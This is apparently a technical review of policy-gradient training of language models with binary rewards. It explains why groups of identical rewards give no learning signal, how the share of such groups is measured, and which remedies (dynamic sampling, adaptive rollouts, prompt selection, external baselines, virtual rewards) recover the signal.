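| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward was perfectly accurate, yet it raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which was designed to have low variance. RLOO also keeps the scale of the rewards, whereas GRPO would undo any compression that shrinks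 all the differences in a group equally.

Higher reward variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward measures, good or bad. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model that produced the highest variance also produced the largest gains in its own score. But that model was inaccurate, and the ground-truth score did not rise as much. With long enough training, learned reward models also did worse than the ground-truth reward, and the ground-truth score sometimes declined.

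### What the group comparison adds

When $p$ is between 0 and 1, a group of equal scores gives an update of exactly zero for a separate reason. RLOO and GRPO compute the baseline from the same few rollouts it is applied to. A baseline set independently of the group can give a nonzero update. For example, suppose the toy policy has $p = 0.05$ and a fixed baseline of 0.5. A correct answer contributes $0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.475$ to the gradient estimate, and a wrong answer contributes $(-0.5) \times (-0.05) = 0.025$. Weighted by their probabilities, these contributions average 0.0475, which is the true gradient. A group of eight wrong answers therefore gives an update of 0.025 in the right direction, whereas RLOO gives zero.

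The toy policy has only two outcomes, so making the wrong one less likely makes the correct one more likely. When a language model rarely solves a prompt, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer may go to other wrong answers. On average the update still helps. The mean score function of the wrong answers is $\nabla \log(1-p) = -\nabla p/(1-p)$, and a group of $G$ answers is all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. If every wrong answer has an advantage of $-c$, all-wrong groups contribute

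$$c\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

to the expected update, as Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*. With $c = 0.5$, $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, this is 35% of the whole gradient. RLOO reaches the same total, but all of it comes from the mixed groups.

As $p$ approaches zero, $\nabla p$ vanishes, but with a fixed baseline the individual updates do not get smaller. At $p = 0$ they are pure noise, because the optimiser lowers the probability of whichever wrong answers it sampled, and these changes average to zero. A critic would reduce the noise by learning to predict low rewards. Once it predicts a reward of 0.05, each wrong answer has an advantage of only −0.05, and the toy policy's update from an all-wrong group shrinks from 0.025 to 0.0025. A good critic therefore brings the update close to zero, which is what a group comparison gives.

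It may also be better to make no update than a noisy one, as *Beyond Variance* (2026) argues for prompts that the model solves about once per group. With $p = 1/8$ and groups of eight, 34% of the groups are all wrong and produce no update, but 39% contain exactly one correct answer, which gets a large advantage. On such prompts, the all-wrong groups waste computation without distorting what the model learns from the others.

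The two causes are easy to confuse because both set in as $p$ nears 0 or 1, as *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Larger groups, resampling or a different baseline can deal with a group whose answers all get the same reward, but to enlarge the expected gradient, the trainer has to change the policy's starting point, the prompts or the reward. A graded reward nearly always breaks the tie within a group, but it enlarges the expected gradient only if it separates answers that the policy is likely to give.

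### Why a binary reward cannot choose among correct policies

When every answer is correct, the reward variance is zero and so is the gradient, as it should be when the expected reward is at its maximum. But many policies reach that maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that spreads probability over all of them. The objective is flat across these policies, with or without a group comparison.

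Which of them training reaches then depends on the optimiser's path. Consider a policy with a separate parameter for each answer. Under exact policy gradient, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, each parameter changes at the rate $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - V)$. Two correct answers earn the same reward and so have the same advantage, $r(y) - V$, but the likelier one's parameter grows faster. Suppose they start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.7. Solving these equations gives a ratio between the correct answers that rises from 2:1 to about 7:1 when the success rate reaches 95%, and to 14:1 at 99%.

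The KL penalty can break the tie in a better way. The policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is proportional to $a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $a(y)$ is the starting model's probability of the answer $y$. This multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor, so it would preserve the 2:1 ratio. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Methods that drop the penalty, such as DAPO, lose this preference.

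Keeping the penalty does not guarantee that the policy avoids collapse either, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot check whether the first and last tokens match. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, although the filtered model gives about half of its probability to the other six correct sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy found put 97% on just one of those three. Policies of the same type could have come much closer to the filtered model. Even a policy able to represent the filtered model exactly collapsed in this way when $\beta$ was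 small.

Dymetman offers this as an explanation for why training raises a language model's chance of answering correctly in a single attempt, but sometimes lowers its chance of producing at least one correct answer in many attempts to below that of the starting model. The argument is qualitative and the example has only 27 possible sequences, so it shows how such a collapse can happen but not how much of the observed decline it explains. A graded reward with a single highest-scoring answer would remove the tie but would not favour variety, because the only policy with the maximum expected reward would always give that answer.

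## How much of real training is lost this way, and is that why progress stops?

In most published measurements of training with binary rewards, between 28% and just over 80% of groups have zero reward variance. Progress often slows in the same runs, but this doesn't show that these groups cause the slowdown. Both may occur because the model cannot solve some prompts or has already mastered them.

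### Measured rates

*VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes images as well as text, with eight answers per question. At the start, about 40% of the questions produced a mix of right and wrong answers. After 256 gradient steps, fewer than 20% did, because the model had become consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others. The researchers then cut their pool of 38,870 questions to about 20,000 that covered a range of difficulty for a model of this size.

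*EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a slower rise in a GRPO run on MATH, also with groups of eight. The share of steps with zero variance rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. Over the whole run, 9,922 of 16,882 steps had zero variance, and they accounted for more than 46 million tokens.

Bay and Yearick estimated how many groups would have zero variance, without training a language model. They used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists how many of 64 answers to each problem Llama-3.1-8B got right. Applying the formula $p^G + (1-p)^G$ to each problem, they estimated that 59% of groups would have zero variance at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$ and 17% at $G = 64$. Groups of eight drawn directly from the recorded answers gave 43%. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 answers had the same score, and Bay and Yearick count these problems as lost at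 any group size. That is too pessimistic, since the model may solve some of them rarely rather than never.

*DAPO* plots only the share of prompts whose sampled answers are all correct. For Qwen2.5-32B with 16 answers per prompt, this share rises and eventually levels off below 100%. Bay and Yearick reproduced this curve fairly well ($R^2 = 0.92$) by shifting the Big-Math solve rates towards mastery. But a generic levelling-off curve fits even better ($R^2 = 0.98$), so the match is weak evidence that their account is right.

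### Why the average success rate misleads

The convexity of the zero-variance formula, $D(p) = p^G + (1-p)^G$, makes a mixed set of prompts lose more groups than its average success rate predicts. Nie and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. The second derivative,

$$D''(p) = G(G-1)\left[\,p^{G-2} + (1-p)^{G-2}\,\right],$$

is positive, so the curve bends upwards everywhere. For two prompts with different success probabilities, the average of their two values of $D$ lies on the straight line between two points of the curve, and this line runs above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends the argument to any number of prompts:

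$$\mathbb{E}_x[D(p_x)] \;\ge\; D(\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]).$$

At $G = 2$ the gap is exactly twice the variance of $p$ across prompts.

Applying the formula to the average success rate can greatly underestimate the loss. When Nie and colleagues began training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the model always failed 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%. Its average success rate was 0.325, for which the formula predicts that 56% of groups are lost at $G = 2$. Calculated prompt by prompt, the loss was 90%. That figure is consistent with the model solving the remaining 20% of prompts half the time, since $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Estimates based on few answers per prompt overstate the share of prompts that the model always fails or always solves, because a prompt it solves 30% of the time fails twice in a row about half the time.

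Counting groups directly avoids this problem. In one run, Nie and colleagues logged 800 groups of four answers over 200 steps. All four answers were wrong in 54.75% of the groups and right in 14.5%, so 69% of the groups had zero variance. The formula predicts 32% based only on the model's accuracy before training, which was about 25%.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, turned this count into a diagnostic. Their Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) is the share of the $N$ groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation $\sigma_j$ is practically zero:

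$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\,\sigma_j < 10^{-6}\,].$$

The threshold is there only to allow for rounding errors, so with binary rewards the ACR is the zero-variance rate. Tracking it takes almost no extra computation because GRPO already computes $\sigma_j$.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports average ACRs of 0.28 to 0.45 for six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 500 MATH problems with eight answers per group. These rates are surprisingly high for problems chosen to be of middling difficulty. The smallest mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved each problem 30% to 50% of the time. At those success rates the formula gives an ACR of at most 0.06, but that model's ACR was 0.40. Either the selection misjudged the difficulty of many problems, or training quickly pushed their success rates towards 0 and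 1.

To find out whether the ACR predicts results, He and colleagues made 245 runs with five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was −0.785, and the best-fitting line was

$$\text{final accuracy (\%)} = 51.4 - 29.6 \times \text{ACR}_{100}.$$

The fitted line predicts a final accuracy of about 45% for an early ACR of 0.2 and about 34% for an early ACR of 0.6. It accounts for 62% of the variance in final accuracy, so a high early ACR is a useful warning that a configuration will end up with low accuracy.

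It is much weaker evidence that zero-variance groups cause stagnation. A larger model starts out more accurate and is also less likely to fail a problem eight times in a row, so a low ACR and a high final accuracy would go together even if zero-variance groups did no harm. Final accuracy also does not measure how much a model improved. In the six main runs, the models with a higher ACR generally improved more:

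| Model | Average ACR | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.45 | 6.8% | 24.6% | +17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.40 | 31.8% | 58.6% | +26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 28.0% | 36.8% | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.35 | 63.0% | 68.9% | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 60.8% | 65.0% | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.28 | 68.4% | 72.5% | +4.1 |

Across these six models, ACR and gain correlate at about +0.75, probably because weak models fail more often and also have more room to improve.

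Changing one setting at a time removes some of this confusion. When He and colleagues raised the group size from 2 to 8, the ACR fell from 0.52 to about 0.2 and accuracy rose, though each prompt also got four times as many answers. Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more random, which produces more mixed groups but also worse answers. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, the ACR fell from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures of 0.3 to 0.5 and then declined.

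All six models scored 6 to 30 points lower on GSM8K after GRPO than before. Zero-variance groups cannot explain this decline, because the runs had no KL penalty and such groups therefore added nothing to the gradient. Part of the drop may come from the testing, since the researchers gave each untrained model the better of two prompt formats.

### Replacing the lost groups

A better test is to change only how training handles zero-variance groups. When He et al. dropped these groups from the batch while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its MATH accuracy rose from 65.0% to 67.1%. Sampling until the batch contained only mixed groups, as DAPO does, raised it to 68.3% but took 1.8 times as many rollouts. Both gains exceed the spread of about 1.5 points between repeated runs, so the lost groups had reduced this model's accuracy, but not by much.

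The same change did more for Qwen2.5-32B in *DAPO*, where it raised the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Changes to the clipping range, the weighting of tokens and the treatment of overlong answers had already raised the score from 30% with plain GRPO to 42%. The researchers added group replacement last, so its share of the gain might have been different in another order.

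The most dramatic result comes from changing the group size. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, 200 steps with groups of four raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to only 28.4%, while groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. Having fewer zero-variance groups could explain some improvement, but it is hard to see how it could explain one this large. At the solve rates in Big-Math, going from four answers per group to eight raises the share of mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, from 41% to 56%. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the same change made the accuracy gain 19 times as large.

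The runs with groups of eight also accumulated gradients over more answers before each update and cut answers off at 192 tokens instead of 256. Answer length may matter a lot, because the untrained model scored 81.4% in a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions that allowed 512 tokens. Many of its failures in training may have been unfinished or badly formatted answers, which a model can learn to avoid quickly once it gets some signal.

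*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which each prompt's group of eight was mixed. Prompts that improved slowly averaged 2.14 such steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts that the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones, so the slow prompts got fewer updates. But each of the 156 prompts in the analysis got an update in at least one of the five runs, and 35 of them got at least as many as the average prompt that the model learned and still improved slowly. A shortage of mixed groups cannot fully explain why those 35 were slow. The researchers had not stored the answers, so they could not rule out that the updates lacked useful content.

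### A student's search for other causes

In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a final report for a Stanford course, Gupta asked whether zero-variance groups explain a stall. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gupta trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 steps with RLOO and groups of eight. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and a response without a readable answer earned 0.

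The share of zero-variance groups stayed at about 28% throughout, but their makeup changed as the share of correct answers rose from 23% to 54%. Groups consisting entirely of wrong but well-formatted answers fell from 27% of all groups at the first step to 1% by the end, while all-correct groups rose from 1% to 24%. The answers also became less varied (a measure of their structural diversity fell from 0.87 to 0.59), but this did not raise the share of zero-variance groups.

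Instead, the share of responses without a readable answer rose from 2% to 26%, and nearly all of these hit the 1,024-token limit in the middle of a search. Gupta tried a penalty for such responses, a curriculum that started with easier problems, more random sampling, further training on the model's own correct answers (once on all of them and once only on those that multiplied or divided), and a doubled token limit at test time. None of these raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt above the original 56.3%, and four lowered it by 5 to 9 points.

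Gupta then sampled 320 answers to each of 50 test problems, 64 from each of five versions of the trained model. Eleven problems received no correct answers. A search through every possible expression showed that all eleven require multiplication or division, while 22 of the 23 problems that every version solved reliably need only addition and subtraction. In one of the eleven, the goal is to make 44 from the numbers 2, 4 and 26, which can be done with $2 \times (26 - 4)$, but none of the model's 89 readable attempts used multiplication or division. Gupta concluded that the model had reached a limit of capability and could carry out a single division but not use one in a longer solution.

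The diagnosis fits these eleven problems well, but it rests on one small model and a single run of each attempted fix. The 28% also understates how many groups lacked a correct answer to learn from. A group that mixed wrong answers with unreadable ones had nonzero advantages, but these only trained the model to write its wrong answers in the right format. With a strictly binary reward, such a group would have had zero variance. None of the attempted fixes replaced the zero-variance groups or changed how RLOO computes advantages, so the study shows that other obstacles existed but doesn't measure how much the lost groups limited learning.

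### Telling the explanations apart

Each of the other possible causes of a plateau can also produce zero-variance groups, so a high overall rate of these groups does not show which cause is responsible. Counting all-wrong and all-correct groups separately, and sampling many more answers to the prompts that remain unsolved, gives more information.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Change that should restart progress |
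|---|---|---|
| Groups are too small to catch rare successes | Most lost groups are all wrong, but hundreds of attempts turn up correct answers | Larger groups or replacement groups on the same prompts |
| The model has reached a limit of capability | Neither the starting model nor the trained one solves the remaining prompts in hundreds of attempts | A stronger model, or data that teaches the missing skill |
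| Answers have lost their diversity | Given many attempts, the starting model solves prompts that the trained one no longer solves | Training that preserves variety, or a return to an earlier checkpoint |
| The prompts are exhausted | Most lost groups are all correct | Harder prompts |

Even the third column needs careful interpretation, because larger groups also reduce gradient noise and harder prompts may require skills the model lacks. A more direct experiment would start from a run that is still improving and randomly discard mixed groups until as few remain as in a stalled run. If training slowed but did not stop, the loss of groups could not by itself explain a complete stop.

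Several explanations can hold at once, each for different prompts. *Where Groups Split* (2026) notes that earlier studies of training found many prompts that stayed solved or unsolved for a whole run. In Gupta's test set of 50 problems, every version of the model solved 23 at least half the time, and no version ever solved 11 others. If the training problems had a similar mix, catching rare successes more often could have helped directly only on problems like the remaining 16.

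## Can the signal be recovered while the reward stays binary?

A trainer can recover some of the signal while keeping the reward binary by sampling until both right and wrong answers appear, picking prompts that are likely to produce both, or changing the baseline so that a group of equal rewards still gives an update. But these methods don't show which wrong answers came closest to being right, because every wrong answer gets a reward of 0.

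A short calculation makes this limit exact. Suppose the trainer computes advantages only from verdicts, meaning the zeros and ones that the checker has given to answers to this prompt. Write $a_1$ for the average advantage of a correct answer and $a_0$ for that of a wrong one. The mean score function is $\nabla p/p$ for correct answers and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ for wrong ones, so the expected update per rollout is

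$$p\,a_1\,\frac{\nabla p}{p} \;-\; (1-p)\,a_0\,\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; (a_1 - a_0)\,\nabla p.$$

For a given prompt, every method of this kind therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction, that of $\nabla p$. The method can change the prompt's weight relative to other prompts, the noise in the update and the number of rollouts it needs, all of which can matter a great deal in practice. To change the direction, the trainer needs information besides the binary rewards, such as the model's confidence in each answer or a teacher's solution.

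### Sampling until the answers differ

The best-known remedy is *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling. The trainer samples a group of 16 answers to each prompt, discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with new prompts until the buffer holds at least 512 groups, and only then updates the model.

If a share $D$ of groups has equal scores, the trainer samples $1/(1-D)$ groups for each one it keeps. That is about 1.5 groups at the 32% estimated for Big-Math with 16 answers, and five groups if the share reaches 80%. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give a different formula, for a trainer that keeps sampling the same prompt until it has at least one right and one wrong answer. If the first answer is correct, the wait for a wrong one averages $1/(1-p)$ further rollouts. If the first is wrong, the wait for a correct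 one averages $1/p$. The expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

This gives 3 rollouts at $p = 0.5$, about 10 at $p = 0.1$, 20 at $p = 0.05$ and 100 at $p = 0.01$. Xu and Ding present these as the numbers of rollouts DAPO's method needs, but DAPO moves on to other prompts instead of sampling the same one again. It avoids long runs of sampling but rarely trains on the prompts that would require them. With groups of 16, it discards 85% of the groups from a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time.

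*DAPO* reports that dynamic sampling hardly changed total training time. Generation time depends mostly on the longest answers, so running extra prompts in parallel adds little, and the model needed fewer steps. Even so, comparing methods by training steps overstates the benefit of dynamic sampling, because each step can include several rounds of sampling.

Dynamic sampling doesn't change the advantages of the groups it keeps, and the groups it discards would have added nothing to the gradient. It therefore works like a larger batch, collecting more rewards that are still binary.

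Two later papers criticise dynamic sampling. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with groups of eight. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. Each step also took over 25% longer. Lian attributes the weaker improvement to the filter, which he says can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the model to learn from the best of the wrong ones. This can't happen in DAPO as published, which only discards whole groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The weaker improvement may be real, but its cause is unclear and the evidence comes from one small model on one puzzle.

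In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that dynamic sampling penalises mistakes on hard prompts too heavily. They prove that its filtering multiplies the average advantage of a correct answer by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of a wrong answer by $1/(1-(1-p)^{G-1})$. For a prompt the model answers correctly 10% of the time ($p = 0.1$), with groups of eight ($G = 8$), these factors are 1.00 and 1.92.

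The theorem is right, but it doesn't show that the filter made the updates lopsided. The average for wrong answers grows because the filter removes all-wrong groups, whose advantages were zero. In each remaining group, the positive and negative advantages still add up to zero. Wrong answers make up a smaller share of the remaining answers, which exactly offsets the difference between the two factors. The expected update from a kept group is the old one multiplied by $1/(1-D)$.

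Their fix still worked. It doubles the advantage of correct answers in groups where fewer than half the answers are correct. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Plain GRPO reached 33.7% and 37.7%, so dynamic sampling and DAPO's other changes together had not lowered accuracy. The doubling gives hard prompts more weight and adds an extra push towards correct answers, much like supervised training on the model's own rare correct answers. Multiplying by 2.5 instead of 2 made the push too large and lowered the smaller model's average to 36.3%.

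A trainer can also make the answers more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts each prompt's sampling temperature according to its history, so that prompts that had stopped producing updates produce them again, and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in mathematics. Setting the temperature separately for each prompt may avoid the loss of accuracy that He and colleagues saw when they raised it for all prompts.

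### Spending more rollouts on hard prompts

DAPO discards a prompt after one group of answers that all receive the same reward. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead keep sampling answers to that prompt. They argue that many prompts look unsolvable only because the trainer samples too few answers. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% in a single attempt but 81.3% at least once in 256 attempts.

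Reinforce-Ada samples answers in rounds. Its balanced version stops sampling a prompt once it has enough right and enough wrong answers, or after 32 answers in total. The trainer then picks four of the answers for the update, two right and two wrong if possible, and uses the success rate over all the sampled answers as the baseline. Another version estimates each prompt's success probability from earlier training and sets the number of rollouts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\hat p}$.

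The theory behind both is that the trainer should maximise the average of $\log p$ instead of $p$. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets ten times the weight of one it solves half the time. Sampling until a fixed number of successes produces this weighting without an estimate of $p$, because a success takes $1/p$ rollouts on average.

On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.3% after GRPO with four answers per prompt, 45.9% after DAPO and 47.6% after the balanced version of Reinforce-Ada. Three other models gained 1.1 to 1.3 points over GRPO. The extra sampling made each step 2.8 times as long for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. The amount of sampling rose again late in training, because the model had become so accurate that wrong answers were hard to find.

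GRPO with 16 answers per prompt reached 47.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from sampling more. Directing the extra rollouts to the right prompts mainly reduces the compute needed. The experiment also provides little evidence about the hardest prompts, because the researchers had removed every problem that the untrained model failed in all 16 attempts. Reinforce-Ada finds rare successes, but it gives all the failures on the same prompt equal reward.

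### Choosing prompts before the model answers them

Dynamic sampling and Reinforce-Ada both generate answers before determining whether a prompt is useful. *Goldilocks RL* tries to predict usefulness from the text of the question. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, acts as the selector and estimates the standard deviation of the rewards for each of eight randomly drawn questions. The trainer takes the question with the highest estimate, except that one time in five it picks at random so that the selector also gets feedback on questions it underrates. The policy then answers the chosen question 16 times. The trainer computes $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ from the observed success rate $\hat p$ and trains the selector to predict this value.

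The main experiments used OpenMathReasoning, which has more than three million problems, so the model rarely saw the same question twice. Goldilocks beat GRPO with all five models, by 2.7 to 4.3 points, and needed 28% to 64% fewer steps to reach GRPO's final accuracy. To keep the hardware equal, Goldilocks ran its selector on one of the eight processors and trained the policy on a correspondingly smaller batch. In repeated runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B with four random seeds, Goldilocks averaged 44.5% and GRPO 40.3%.

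Predicting the spread of rewards, as Goldilocks does, worked better than aiming for medium difficulty. An older method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, predicts each question's success probability and selects questions near a target. It kept the average reward closer to 0.5 than Goldilocks did but produced more zero-variance groups, since a mixture of very easy and very hard questions also averages 0.5. With most of the models, it performed worse than plain GRPO.

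If questions recur often, the trainer can use the model's past results to choose among them. MoPPS does this by keeping a running estimate of the success probability for each question. On Polaris, a set of about 50,000 problems, Goldilocks did better than MoPPS with four of the models, but with Qwen2.5-7B, MoPPS reached 38.9% and Goldilocks 36.0%. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects questions without generating extra answers, and balances those likely to give mixed groups against those whose usefulness is still uncertain.

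More mixed groups do not always lead to a better final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts with a high expected learning signal and reuses them later with fresh answers. This greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts and sped up early learning, but accuracy then levelled off and the baseline caught up. Perhaps the model had little left to learn from the reused prompts, which would be less of a problem for Goldilocks because it has millions of questions. Both methods change how often the model practises on each prompt, but the checker still gives only binary rewards.

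### Taking the baseline from outside the group

A group of equal scores cancels out only because the baseline comes from the same answers. Xu and Ding replace the group with a memory. Their method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), samples one answer per prompt and compares it with a running estimate $\hat v$ of the prompt's success probability. The estimate rests on two counts, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, which the trainer updates after each reward $r$:

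$$\alpha \leftarrow \rho\,\alpha + r, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \rho\,\beta + (1-r), \qquad \hat v = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The factor $\rho$ is below 1 and shrinks when the policy has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt, so old results count for less. In the experiments, the counts were equivalent to 8 to 25 recent answers. Their starting values came from eight answers per prompt by the untrained model. The advantage is $r - \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the estimate from before the new answer. If $\hat v = 0.05$, a correct answer gets +0.95 and a wrong one gets −0.05. SPO then standardises the advantages across the whole batch.

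Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and let it run Python code. In each step, GRPO sampled eight answers to each of 256 prompts, while SPO sampled one answer to each of 2,048. Under GRPO, the share of answers in zero-variance groups rose from about 60% to over 80%. Under SPO, almost no answers had a near-zero advantage. Single-answer accuracy across five competition benchmarks was still almost the same, at 55.7% for GRPO and 56.0% for SPO. SPO did better in majority votes over 32 answers, scoring 63.8% to GRPO's 60.4%. SPO also samples uncertain prompts more often, so this gain may not come entirely from the baseline.

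The result is modest partly because $\hat v$, like an accurate critic, gives most answers only a small advantage on prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Xu and Ding reasonably regard this as accurate prediction rather than wasted computation, but the model still learns little from those answers.

SPO may have a clearer advantage in speed when some answers take much longer than others, for instance when the model calls external tools, because a group method has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. In a simulation, SPO collected 24 answers in 112 seconds, while a group method took 486 seconds. However, SPO kept the first 24 of 48 answers to finish, which could favour short answers in real training.

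Nie and colleagues use a baseline that needs no memory at all. Their Sign advantage is

$$A = 2r - 1,$$

or +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is the reward minus a fixed baseline of 0.5, doubled. They compared it with a version of Dr. GRPO that, despite the name, keeps the division by the standard deviation. Each run trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four. Over seven random seeds, Sign averaged 73.8% and the Dr. GRPO variant 28.4%, a difference of 45.4 points. The worst Sign run (64.6%) was far ahead of the best run of the variant (30.6%).

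Other tests gave much smaller differences:

| Test | Runs (variant / Sign) | Dr. GRPO variant | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of 4 | 7 / 7 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, groups of 8 | 7 / 5 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| 200 GSM8K questions, answers of up to 512 tokens | 1 / 1 | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| MATH-500, groups of 4 | 1 / 1 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| MATH-500, groups of 8 | 3 / 3 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The untrained model had already scored 81.4% on the test with 512 tokens, which suggests that much of the 45-point difference comes from learning to give complete, readable answers rather than learning arithmetic. Penalising every answer in an all-wrong group may work unusually well for teaching this, because unfinished answers share an obvious fault. On MATH-500 with groups of eight, the three Sign runs scored between 21.4% and 43.4%, and the variant's runs scored between 32.0% and 32.8%.

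The expected updates were also fairly similar. At $p = 0.25$, Nie and colleagues calculate an average update of $2.0\,\nabla p$ for Sign and $1.4\,\nabla p$ for the variant. They also tried an advantage that has a smaller average update, $1.0\,\nabla p$, but still trains on unanimous groups. It reached 45.9%, so a larger step alone does not explain the result. The difference seems to come from how regularly the updates arrive. The runs used only four groups per step, and 69% of the variant's groups were unanimous. If groups were independent, nearly a quarter of its steps would have had no reward-driven update.

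Sign works only when the model occasionally succeeds. It did not improve the weaker Qwen3.5-2B, which started and ended at 17.4%. Nie and colleagues did not compare Sign with dynamic sampling or SPO, so it is unknown whether Sign outperforms other remedies. Like SPO, Sign uses verdicts that GRPO discards, but it gives every wrong answer to a prompt the same penalty.

### Adding a contrast inside the group

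Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), a method from He and colleagues, keeps the group baseline and adds invented rewards to it. When the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) in a batch exceeds a moving threshold, AVSPO adds $K$ virtual rewards to each unanimous group, where $K$ is $G\sqrt{\text{ACR}}$ rounded up. These rewards have no answers attached and only affect the mean and standard deviation that the trainer uses to compute the advantages of the real answers.

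For a group of eight in a batch where 56% of groups are unanimous, $K = 6$. If all eight answers are wrong, the virtual rewards are six evenly spaced values from 0.1 down to 0.017. The 14 rewards then have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.034, so every real answer gets an advantage of −0.73. If all eight are right, the virtual rewards run from 0.86 down to 0.14, and every real answer gets +0.73. The two advantages are the same size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the virtual rewards. For the same reason, the choice of 0.1 as the highest value has practically no effect on the advantage.

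Within unanimous groups, AVSPO is thus a weaker form of the Sign advantage. Its rewards look graded but do not distinguish better answers from worse ones. The virtual rewards bias the gradient, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but the calculation at the start of this section shows that this bias changes only the length of a prompt's expected update, not its direction.

AVSPO lowered the ACR from 28–45% to 11–18% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO, for models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The accuracy gain is the better evidence, because the virtual rewards lower the ACR by construction when they make a group's standard deviation nonzero.

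RL-ZVP, a method by Le and colleagues, uses information that verdicts do not contain. In a zero-variance group, it sets each token's advantage according to its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it chose the token. Tokens in the same answer can then get different advantages, so the update can point in a new direction. But high entropy may come just before either a good step or a bad one. LENS, which *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes alongside RL-ZVP, penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. The answers in an all-wrong group then get different penalties, but a confident wrong answer may be closer to the solution than a less confident one.

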